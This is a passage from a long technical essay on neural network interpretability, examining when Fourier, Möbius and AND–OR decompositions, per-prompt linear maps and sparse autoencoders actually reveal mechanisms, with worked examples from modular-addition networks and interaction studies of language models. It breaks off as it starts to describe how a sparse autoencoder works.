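The main evidence that the maps reveal something is their low-dimensional structure. Any matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength. Golden measures how concentrated the strengths are by their stable rank, which is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. For the first token of 100 short phrases, the stable rank averaged 1.01 for one Qwen 3 model and 1.06 for one Llama 3 model, so a single pair dominated. He concludes that a few directions can approximate the whole computation.

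A low stable rank isn't enough to support this conclusion. A matrix with strengths 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, but both directions contribute equally to the output if the input measures 0.1 along the strong direction and 1 along the weak one. Multiplying many matrices, even random ones, can also concentrate the strengths in a few directions, so the finding needs a comparison with random-weight models, which Golden's main text doesn't include.

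He also converts the strongest directions back into words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", a Llama model predicted "most". The output directions corresponded to candidates such as "most" and "first". The input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some unrelated words. But the matrix we wrote down without looking inside the network would also give directions that convert to such words. Its only output direction is the output embedding, which corresponds to the most likely next words, and its only input direction is the token's own embedding.

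The weaker directions are better evidence, because nothing guarantees what they contain. For "The broken", one of Qwen's weaker directions included the Chinese words for breakable things such as bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Golden found such multilingual patterns in 38 of the 100 phrases for Qwen, but mostly not in Llama. The exact match alone would not reveal this difference between the two trained models.

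Golden also used the matrices to change what models write. He calculated them at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of a new prompt, and blended the result into that layer. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and two others mentioned the bridge in sentences about Arizona and New York. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture real meanings. But the matrix built from the output alone would also add a multiple of the old prompt's activations, and researchers already steer models by adding such vectors. To show that the detailed structure of his matrices matters, one would have to compare their effects with those of the output-only matrix.

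Each map applies to only one prompt. Golden acknowledges that the map becomes extremely different a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always real tokens, never points in between. Yet we often want to know what the model would have predicted if a word had been different, and we can't work that out from the original matrices. Replacing "bridge" with "road", for example, requires running the model again and calculating new ones.

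The maps are also large. For the smallest Llama model Golden describes in detail, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, so the map for an eight-token prompt contains about 75 million numbers. The maps for about 40 such prompts would contain as many numbers as the model has parameters. Golden proposes computing the strongest directions for many prompts and looking for patterns across them. If the same directions had the same effects across prompts, we could use them to predict the model's behaviour on a prompt before calculating its map.

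## When is a Fourier expansion the mechanism and when only a description?

A Fourier expansion writes a function as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, size and starting point. Nearly every function has one, including functions that no wave-like process produced. But some neural networks do calculate with waves. The best-studied examples learn to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. To show that the waves were part of the mechanism, researchers had to find out how the networks produce and combine them. They found that networks with the same kind of waves can combine them in different ways.

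### An ellipse from two circles

As a point goes round a circle at constant speed, its height rises and falls in a wave. A sum of waves in two dimensions is therefore a sum of circular motions, in which the centre of each circle moves around the circle before it.

Suppose a point goes anticlockwise round a circle of radius 4 once a year. It carries the centre of a circle of radius 1, and a second point goes clockwise round this small circle, also once a year. When both have turned through an angle t, the second point is at

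x = 4 cos t + cos t = 5 cos t

y = 4 sin t − sin t = 3 sin t

which is an ellipse with half-axes 5 and 3.

Planets also move in ellipses, but with different timing. By Kepler's laws, the Sun would be 4 units from the centre of this ellipse, at (4, 0), and the line from the Sun to the planet would sweep out equal areas in equal times. The planet would therefore move fastest near the Sun and get from (5, 0) to (0, 3) in 12.3% of its year, whereas the two circles take 25% of their period. Two circles are enough to trace the ellipse, but matching the planet's timing as well takes infinitely many.

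Combined circular motions can also trace curves that look nothing like an orbit, such as a square. The circles have radii in the proportions 1, 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and turn at 1, 3, 5, 7 times the basic speed, and so on, with successive circles turning in opposite directions.

### Epicycles

Ancient astronomers described planetary motion with circles of this kind. A planet moved on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved round a larger one, the deferent. In 1960 Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, argued against historians who had linked the failure of Ptolemy's astronomy to weak mathematical tools. The tools were extremely powerful, since enough circles can match any reasonable periodic path, even a square orbit. A good match is therefore not evidence that anything in the sky turns in circles.

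The essay *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* calls it "pure myth" that astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system collapsed, and the historian Owen Gingerich gave a talk at the American Institute of Physics (2017) on the detective work needed to demolish the story. A count quoted in *From Kepler to Ptolemy 14* (2025) gives Ptolemy 15 circles for the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets in longitude, and Copernicus 18. An inability to fit the data was not why astronomers abandoned circles, either. According to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985), fairly simple extensions, some with only one or two extra epicycles, could have matched Tycho Brahe's observations. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* describes the modern claim that Ptolemy was doing an early form of Fourier analysis as "Good math, bad history" and traces it to an oversimplified reading of Hanson.

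A model could also fit astronomers' measurements and be wrong about quantities they hadn't measured. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon predicted its direction well, but made its distance vary so much that its apparent size should have changed noticeably, which it doesn't. This worried Copernicus, who used a different arrangement of circles that predicted the directions about equally well.

In *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, Gallavotti defends the circles as real celestial mechanics. He points out that the ancient theories used only a few basic frequencies, and that every other frequency was a whole-number combination of these. Hipparchus, Ptolemy and Copernicus all described the Moon's longitude with the same two basic frequencies. The angles on the circles also describe the state of the system, so changing them gives other possible motions of the same system. Newton's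 theory of gravity, which Gallavotti calls the "most brilliant confirmation" of the Greek idea, later made it possible to calculate the frequencies and the combinations from the forces.

This idea could have been wrong, because although circles can match a finite stretch of any motion, only some motions keep to a few basic frequencies forever. Poincaré showed that the series astronomers used to calculate planetary motions generally don't converge. In the 1950s Kolmogorov, who also proved the superposition theorem, showed that when the disturbances are small enough, most choices of basic frequencies still have a motion whose series converges. Other motions of the same system can be chaotic.

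### Addition modulo 113

To add modulo 113, we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. The possible remainders, from 0 to 112, are called residues.

A function on the residues is just a list of 113 numbers, and every such list is a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. The wave with frequency k goes through k full cycles as the input runs through all the residues. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine, so there are 1 + 2 × 56 = 113 sizes to adjust, exactly enough to match 113 numbers. A list of random numbers has such an expansion, and so do the weights of an untrained network. (The ±1 polynomial for majority is the Fourier expansion for on/off inputs.)

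In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of residues. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

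In the trained network, the input embeddings had substantial components at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later layers mainly used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Correct answers alone don't guarantee that so few frequencies are used, because a lookup table that scores the right answer 1 and every other answer 0 contains all 56 equally.

The researchers then worked out what the network does with each frequency. Write w for 2πk/113. The network represents the input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

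cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

It scores each possible answer c with one more identity:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

These identities give precise predictions about the network's internals. In the top line, for example, the coefficients of the two products must be equal in size and opposite in sign. For k = 14, Nanda and colleagues found the hidden-layer direction that the output weights use as this cosine. Its two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). For each of the ten such directions (a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies), the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

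### Why several waves are better than one

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the cosine is 1 for every k. For a wrong answer it is less than 1, but sometimes only just. These are the scores for 100 + 50, giving the five frequencies equal weight:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
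| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With k = 14 alone, 45 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make it beat 37. It scores this high because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113, a full cycle, so a step of 8 hardly changes the wave. The other frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, each 16 away from 37, and they score barely half as much as the right answer.

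The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a bound for frequencies chosen at random. By their formula, when p = 113, four frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough.

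### Taking the waves away

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's error much larger. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%. In the hidden layer, keeping only the ten directions halved the error, and removing them made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

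The same network earlier in training serves as a control. For about the first 1,400 passes it was memorising its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. It gradually came to rely on them between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. That accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised solution.

In a later study, *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared removing the strongest frequencies with removing random ones. They trained networks to add modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. Removing the six strongest from the input weights reduced accuracy to 19%, while removing six at random left it at 62%. In these networks, the strongest frequencies therefore matter more than randomly chosen ones, though those matter too.

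### Clock and pizza

The trigonometric method is called the clock algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks also place the numbers on circles but then do something else.

These networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 10 and 3 lies about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at 15°. The average for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, lies near the edge at 195°, directly opposite. Both averages are on the same line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The network can find the answer by finding which line the average is closest to, or equivalently, which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in.

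In symbols, the average of the two points is at a distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The scores of the two algorithms are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

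Both algorithms start from the same waves, and for each frequency both give the right answer the highest score. But the pizza algorithm has a weakness when the inputs are opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close.

Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give the two inputs equal weight. They then compared how a small change to each input's representation affects the score. In a pizza network the two effects should be the same, because only the average matters. Their similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

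The researchers also kept only one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles.

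### Why variance explained can't settle it

With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores of the network with fixed attention. The clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might well have accepted it.

Sager and colleagues measured the overlap by generating artificial scores from each algorithm and fitting them with the waves of the other. In both directions, the fit explained 81% of the variance.

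This number follows from the formulas alone. The pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Over all pairs of inputs, this factor averages about 2/π, and its square averages about ½. The best multiple of the clock formula therefore explains

(2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

of the variance in the pizza scores, and the calculation is the same the other way round. A fit of 81% is exactly what we would expect from a perfect pizza network that never runs the clock algorithm.

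Two other measurements do separate the algorithms. One is how much the fit improves when the pizza waves are added to the clock waves. The explained variance rose by 0.19 for artificial pizza scores but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, about the same as for random noise.

Zhong and colleagues introduced the other measure, distance irrelevance. It measures how much the right answer's score varies when the difference between a and b is held fixed, relative to how much it varies overall. In a pizza network the difference largely determines the score, so distance irrelevance is low. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 in their pizza network and 0.85 in their clock network. Sager and colleagues found values above 0.97 in every network they checked, so they ruled out the pizza algorithm.

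A poor fit can be as misleading as a good one. In Sager and colleagues' standard networks, the clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the scores, but the formula alone gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The remaining variance could in principle contain a second method, but it was mostly different from one training run to the next.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose we want to find a number between 0 and 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition gives 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second gives 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

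A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but each frequency still gives an approximate clue. A hidden unit with k = 14 that responds most strongly to 37 responds almost as strongly to 29 and 45, and a little less to 21 and 53. Units with other frequencies respond to other sets of numbers, and the right answer is the number in all the sets. McCracken and colleagues found units of this kind in clock networks, pizza networks and ordinary multilayer networks. Replacing the units with fitted waves generally preserved accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first layer did.

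This description explains why networks with different designs learn similar waves. But it leaves out the factor that depends on a − b, so it can't explain why a pizza network does poorly on nearly opposite inputs. Predicting the network's errors still requires knowing that it averages its inputs.

Knowing that a network uses the full clock algorithm is not enough to predict all of its behaviour. Sager and colleagues changed the training rule so that every unit in a layer received a learning signal of the same size. The networks still used the clock's waves, but they spread the calculation over the equivalent of about 254 of the layer's 256 units instead of 154. They were more robust to the deletion of units, but networks trained with the original rule adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

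### Looking for the wrong waves

The mechanism doesn't have to use only a few frequencies, because the number we find depends on which waves we look for. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used all the frequencies equally, which made multiplication look like a messier calculation than addition.

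*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the choice of waves. For any prime, every residue except 0 is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, we can use powers of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and looking up exponent 5 in the top row. This gives the number 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The exponents repeat every 6 steps, so multiplying becomes adding on another clock. With waves that run through the residues in order of their exponents, only a few frequencies were needed to describe the network's representation of its inputs, and the network's hidden units fell into groups with one frequency each.

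Every function on the nonzero residues can also be expanded in these waves, so the existence of the new expansion is no more remarkable than that of the old one. The new expansion is better evidence of a mechanism because it needs only a few waves, and those waves fit a procedure for multiplying.

### How training produces the waves

Researchers can now explain in some detail where the waves come from. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network with one hidden layer of 512 units that adds modulo 23. After training, each unit used a wave of a single frequency, but together the units used all eleven frequencies.

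Their theory mostly concerns units that square their input. Suppose a unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is the wave's starting point, or phase. The square of this sum contains cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). In the trained network, the unit's output weight for each answer c was proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the input phase. Multiplying the two gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)

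The left-hand term is the clock's score, and the other term is noise that depends on φ. Units with the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so when the network adds them up, the noise cancels and the score remains.

The cancellation is imperfect. Squaring also produces waves in 2a and 2b, which leave false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the true one. For 3 + 5, the network's score peaks at 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10. Someone who assumed that the network computes only the clock formula would not predict the smaller peaks.

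The starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up with. At first, every unit contains a random mixture of all the frequencies. He et al. prove that a frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if its output phase starts close to twice its input phase. The fastest-growing frequency's lead increases exponentially, and the others become negligible. We therefore shouldn't expect another network to use the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, even if it adds modulo 113 in the same way.

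The waves needn't account for much of a network's activity. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks to add modulo 31 and measured the share of the variation in the hidden layer that depends only on a + b. Over a period in which the training error barely changed, this share rose from about 2% to 12%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The share would reach only 40% even in an ideal network of squaring units, because squaring also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b.

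A larger share doesn't mean that a network can use the waves, so Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained a separate output layer on the same hidden units, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 training steps before the network did. During those steps, the hidden layer already held what was needed to add correctly, but the network's own output layer still got many answers wrong.

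## Does having few terms make a decomposition explanatory?

A function that needs only a few terms of its Fourier expansion is unusual, so a short expansion can be informative. Researchers have found short expansions for how language models respond to individual texts when some of the words are hidden. But the number of terms depends on the choice of building blocks and on how researchers hide the words, and even a short expansion may not show how a model computes its output.

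### Words as switches

Suppose a model scores how positive the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" is. We can mask any combination of its six words, usually by replacing each with a placeholder, and run the model again. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that a BERT model scores the full sentence +0.98, but −0.96 when "never" is masked. Each word acts as an on/off switch, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. For a text of n words, the model's output is a function of n switches, with one value for each of the 2ⁿ settings.

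Such a function has two standard expansions, which for majority are the 0/1 and ±1 polynomials. The Möbius expansion represents a present word as 1 and a masked word as 0, so each term adds a fixed amount if every word in some group is present and nothing otherwise. The Fourier expansion uses +1 and −1 instead, so each term adds a fixed amount if an even number of words in the group are masked and subtracts it if the number is odd. Each expansion has 2ⁿ coefficients, exactly enough to match the function's 2ⁿ values, so both exist for every model and every text.

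Suppose a model scores "never fails" as +1, either word alone as −1, and a fully masked text as 0. With N for "never" and F for "fails", the expansions are

Möbius: −N − F + 3NF

Fourier: (−1 + N + F + 3NF) / 4

Both decompositions are exact, but "never" has a weight of −1 in the Möbius decomposition and +¼ in the Fourier decomposition. The Möbius weight is the effect of adding the word when all the others are masked. The Fourier weight is half the word's average effect over all the ways of masking the others. Adding "never" lowers the score by 1 if "fails" is masked and raises it by 2 if "fails" is present, so its average effect is ½ and its Fourier weight is ¼.

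### One term or a thousand

The number of terms can also change completely. We can add a third set of building blocks, OR terms, which contribute a fixed amount when at least one word in a group is present. These are the numbers of terms that three functions of ten switches need, counting any constant:

| Function | Möbius (AND) terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 if all ten are on, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
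| 1 if at least one is on, otherwise 0 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| +1 if an even number are on, otherwise −1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

In the first row, the Möbius term is the product of all ten switches. With ±1 switches, this product becomes (1 + x₁)/2 · … · (1 + x₁₀)/2, which expands to 1,024 terms of equal size. The last row is the parity function, whose Fourier term is the product of the ten ±1 switches. With 0/1 switches, that product becomes (1 − 2x₁) · … · (1 − 2x₁₀), which also expands to 1,024 terms.

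Sparsity therefore depends on both the function and the basis. In the networks that multiply modulo a prime, for example, only one ordering of the residues gave a few waves.

A simple mechanism may also have no short expansion in either standard basis. For a majority vote among 21 people, the Möbius and Fourier expansions each have 1,048,576 terms. Yet a network can compute the result with two hidden units, as ReLU(t − 10) − ReLU(t − 11), where t is the number of yes votes. The 21 Fourier terms for single votes account for about 65% of the variance, and the rest is spread across more than a million small terms. Someone who accepted only short expansions would miss the explanation that the network counts votes.

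### Searching long texts

For texts of about 20 words, we can run a model on every masking. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues did this for a sentiment task and a question-answering task, and a few thousand of the million or so Möbius terms reproduced the model's outputs almost perfectly. This is a real finding, because the 3,000 largest Fourier terms would explain only about 3% of the variance in random outputs.

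Longer texts require a search for the large terms. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses Fourier terms because small errors in the model's outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients. By contrast, a Möbius coefficient for ten words is computed by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, which makes independent random errors 32 times larger. SPEX runs the model on masked versions of the text, chosen to mix the Fourier terms in known ways. It then identifies the words in each large term with an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy channels. It subtracts the terms it has found and repeats the search.

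SPEX can find interactions among about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. In tests on film reviews and two sets of questions about longer passages, its expansion matched the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. Each test used 10,000 random maskings per text.

They also report that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent of the coefficients were non-zero. This figure is weak evidence of sparsity, because a text of 1,000 words has about 10³⁰¹ possible terms, and any list that fits on a computer is a tiny fraction of them. The match on new maskings is much better evidence.

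SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using a regularity in the terms. If a group of words has a large term, the groups left after dropping one word also have large terms in over 80% of cases. Decision trees learn functions with this structure well, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to predict the model's outputs and extracts the Fourier terms from them. About 200 terms matched the outputs as well as the full set did, even for reviews of 256 to 512 words.

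These tests mostly use text with about half its words masked. A random masking of a 400-word review nearly always leaves between 170 and 230 words, and the full review is one of 2⁴⁰⁰ possible maskings. Suppose the model adds 1 to the score only when ten particular words are all present. This effect appears in one random masking in 1,024, so an expansion can omit it and still fit very well on average, but the expansion's prediction for the full review will be wrong by 1.

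Dropping small Fourier terms can also distort other scores that researchers calculate from the remaining terms. ProxySPEX keeps the fewest terms that account for 95% of the total squared size. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) shows that this cutoff affects the accuracy of these scores, and that keeping more terms takes much more computation.

Butler and colleagues' second test does start from the full text. They used each method to choose the words whose removal should change the output most, then removed those words. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing the choices of a method that scores words separately.

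### Counting ANDs and ORs

A research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University treats large Möbius terms as the patterns a network uses for inference. In the sentence "he is a green hand", for example, a network might have a term for "green" and "hand" together that pushes its output towards the meaning "beginner". Two members of the group, Li and Zhang (2023), acknowledge in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the terms might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the right total. They argue that real concepts should also be few, recur across inputs and across networks trained for the same task, and consistently favour the same category.

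They tested networks on tables, images and 3D shapes, counting a term as salient if it was larger than 5% of the largest term. Each input had about 20 to 80 salient terms. In a network that recognises motorbikes, the term for the light, front wheel and middle of the frame raised the score in all five examples they show. They found that trained networks usually had terms that recurred across inputs, though they also describe extreme cases where terms did not recur.

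Later work adds OR terms. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose ten meaningful words from each prompt, left the rest of the prompt in place, and ran each model on all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked words. They report that a prompt typically has 50 to 150 AND and OR terms.

This count depends partly on the fitting procedure. Ten words give 1,023 AND terms and 1,023 OR terms, about twice as many as there are outputs to match, so infinitely many combinations match them exactly. The researchers choose the split between ANDs and ORs that minimizes the total size of the terms, which favours having few of them. They also let each output shift by up to 1% of the difference between the scores for the full and fully masked prompts.

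They found that two models typically shared 2 to 22 terms for the same prompt and differed on 58 to 78. Two random sets of 80 terms, drawn from the 2,046 possible, would share about three, so the smallest overlaps could be due to chance. However, the shared terms were larger and involved fewer words. Among the more advanced models, the shared terms accounted for 61% to 77% of the score.

That percentage is calculated after positive and negative terms have cancelled. Shared terms that add up to 1 would get a share of 67% even if the model also had unshared terms of +5 and −4.5. Lou and colleagues regard cancelling terms as noise, but masking a word that belongs to only one of them stops them from cancelling. They also chose a predicted word that both models rated highly, which makes agreement more likely. They used 20 examples from each of two datasets and describe the study as exploratory.

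### When sparsity is guaranteed

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that a network has few large Möbius terms if it meets three conditions:

1. No term involves more than some fixed number of words.
2. On average, the score rises as more words become visible.
3. The average score doesn't fall too fast as words disappear. With a fraction q of the words visible, it is at least q^p times the score for the full text, for some positive number p.

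If p is 1, half the words must give at least half the score on average, but if p is 10, they may give as little as a thousandth of it. For small p, the proved limit on the number of large terms grows roughly as a low power of n, while the number of possible terms grows as 2ⁿ. The limit is much weaker when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and Lou and colleagues found such cancellation among their unshared terms.

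Ren and colleagues tested three language models on sentences from a question-answering dataset, using ten words from each sentence. They discarded sentences where the model had low confidence or predicted a filler word such as "the". These are the averages, out of 1,024 possible terms:

| Model | Sentences meeting condition 2 | Large terms found | Proved limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
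| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

Sentences that failed the second condition had more terms, averaging 43 to 80, but still far fewer than 1,024. The conditions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. In these models p was about 0.9 to 1.5, compared with 9.9 to 19.7 in a small network trained on parity.

The paper also lists cases where the terms are not sparse, including random noise, parity, the sine of the sum of the inputs, and an OR over many inputs. Ren and colleagues reply that a wide OR, such as "any of these patches is blue" for recognising sky, can count as a single concept. They set parity aside as untypical of classification. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) defends the first condition by arguing that terms with very many inputs usually represent overfitting, so networks are unlikely to learn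 them. These replies may be right about common tasks, but a network could still follow a simple rule, such as parity, and have no short list of AND terms.

### What does "off" mean?

The terms also depend on what replaces a masked input, even when the function and the input stay the same. If off means 0 in the earlier example of xy at the point (2, 3), the function is zero unless both switches are on, so its Möbius expansion has a single term of 6 for the pair. If off means 1, the four values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the expansion has four terms: a constant of 1, then 1 for x, 2 for y and 2 for the pair.

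Researchers turn inputs "off" in many ways. SPEX replaces words with a special token and blurs parts of images, while Li and Zhang mostly use an input's average value over the dataset. Ren and colleagues mention related work that chooses the replacement value to make the terms sparse. Sparsity is then partly a result of that choice, so it is weaker evidence about the network.

The choice of switches matters too. Ren and colleagues' prompts had at least 30 words, but only ten could be masked, so the counts don't cover interactions among the others. But in a network that recognises handwritten digits, the terms remained sparse when they enlarged the image patches used as inputs from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7.

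### Are untrained networks sparse as well?

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured AND and OR terms before and during training, using ten inputs at a time. Before training, most of the total strength was in medium-sized terms, which involved around half the inputs. Early in training, these terms and the larger ones faded, leaving terms with only a few inputs. Larger terms then gradually returned, at about the time the networks began to overfit. The networks also used larger terms for images that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

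The researchers explain the starting pattern by assuming that an untrained network's terms are random noise of equal spread. There are 252 ways to choose five inputs out of ten but only ten ways to choose one, so most of the noise falls on terms that combine about half the inputs. Under this assumption, nearly 900 of the 1,023 AND terms would exceed 5% of the largest, compared with a few dozen in trained networks, so sparsity would separate trained networks from random ones.

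However, random weights don't always produce noise of this kind. A model that adds up a random score for each of ten words has at most ten Möbius terms, or eleven Fourier terms counting the constant. It is sparser than any of the language models, even though it has learned nothing. A test of sparsity therefore needs an untrained control with the same architecture, masking and fitting procedure. The sizes of the groups may be a better sign of training than the number of terms.

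### From one text to another

The AND–OR studies calculate their terms from all 1,024 maskings, so the full set of terms must reproduce the outputs. Reproducing the outputs with only the large terms shows that they can be compressed, but it doesn't test whether the terms predict outputs for new maskings. SPEX and ProxySPEX do pass that kind of test.

Each expansion describes only one text, so it is harder to apply to new ones. It predicts the effect of hiding "never", but not of changing it to "always". To test how well terms carry over, Zhang and colleagues averaged them over the images in a category and compared the results for training images and new ones. The overlap fell steadily as the number of inputs in a term rose. The smaller terms are therefore more likely to be general patterns, while many of the larger ones may be specific to particular images.

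### What happens between input and output?

Even terms that carry over to new texts depend only on the model's outputs, whereas an SAE's dictionary describes its activations. The three networks for majority have identical expansions in every basis, and a table storing a model's output for every masking would have the same expansion as the model. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, not to the architecture or to sparse features inside the network. This explains why sparsity is so common, but also makes sparsity poor evidence about mechanisms.

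In one case study for SPEX, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a large interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction shows which words to investigate, but a model that misread the trolley's direction might show the same interaction. Rewriting the puzzle with different words would help to tell these explanations apart.

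Similarly, agreement with human annotations does not show how a model combines sentences. In a passage of 128 sentences, SPEX's most important three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are flat lists, whereas SPEX's terms are logical combinations.

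Butler and colleagues describe finding the combinations of inputs that matter as a "precursor and complement" to studying how a model computes with them. They also applied ProxySPEX inside a Llama model, where they switched off attention heads, the parts that move information between words, instead of the words themselves. The resulting terms therefore do concern the network's parts, and they allowed the researchers to remove more heads than a method that scored each head separately.

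## Must a decomposition come out the same each time it is computed?

A formula determines the Fourier terms of a function, so everyone who calculates them gets the same answer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are instead trained from random starting values. Two SAEs trained on the same network can learn mostly different features, so they can't both give the full list of features that the network uses.

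Researchers can check stability by rerunning a method on the same network and data with a new random seed, changing the input or data slightly, or applying the method to a related network. A new seed doesn't change the network, so any disagreement between runs comes from the method. But results from related networks may disagree because the networks themselves differ. For example, networks that add modulo 113 can learn different frequencies, so a method that found the same five frequencies in all of them would be wrong.

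An explanation can also be unstable under small changes in the input. With the nearest-zero rule for Taylor expansions, for example, such a change moved all the credit for xy from one variable to the other.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the list of activations x from one layer of a network and rewrites it in two steps. The encoder calculates a number for each feature in the dictionary:

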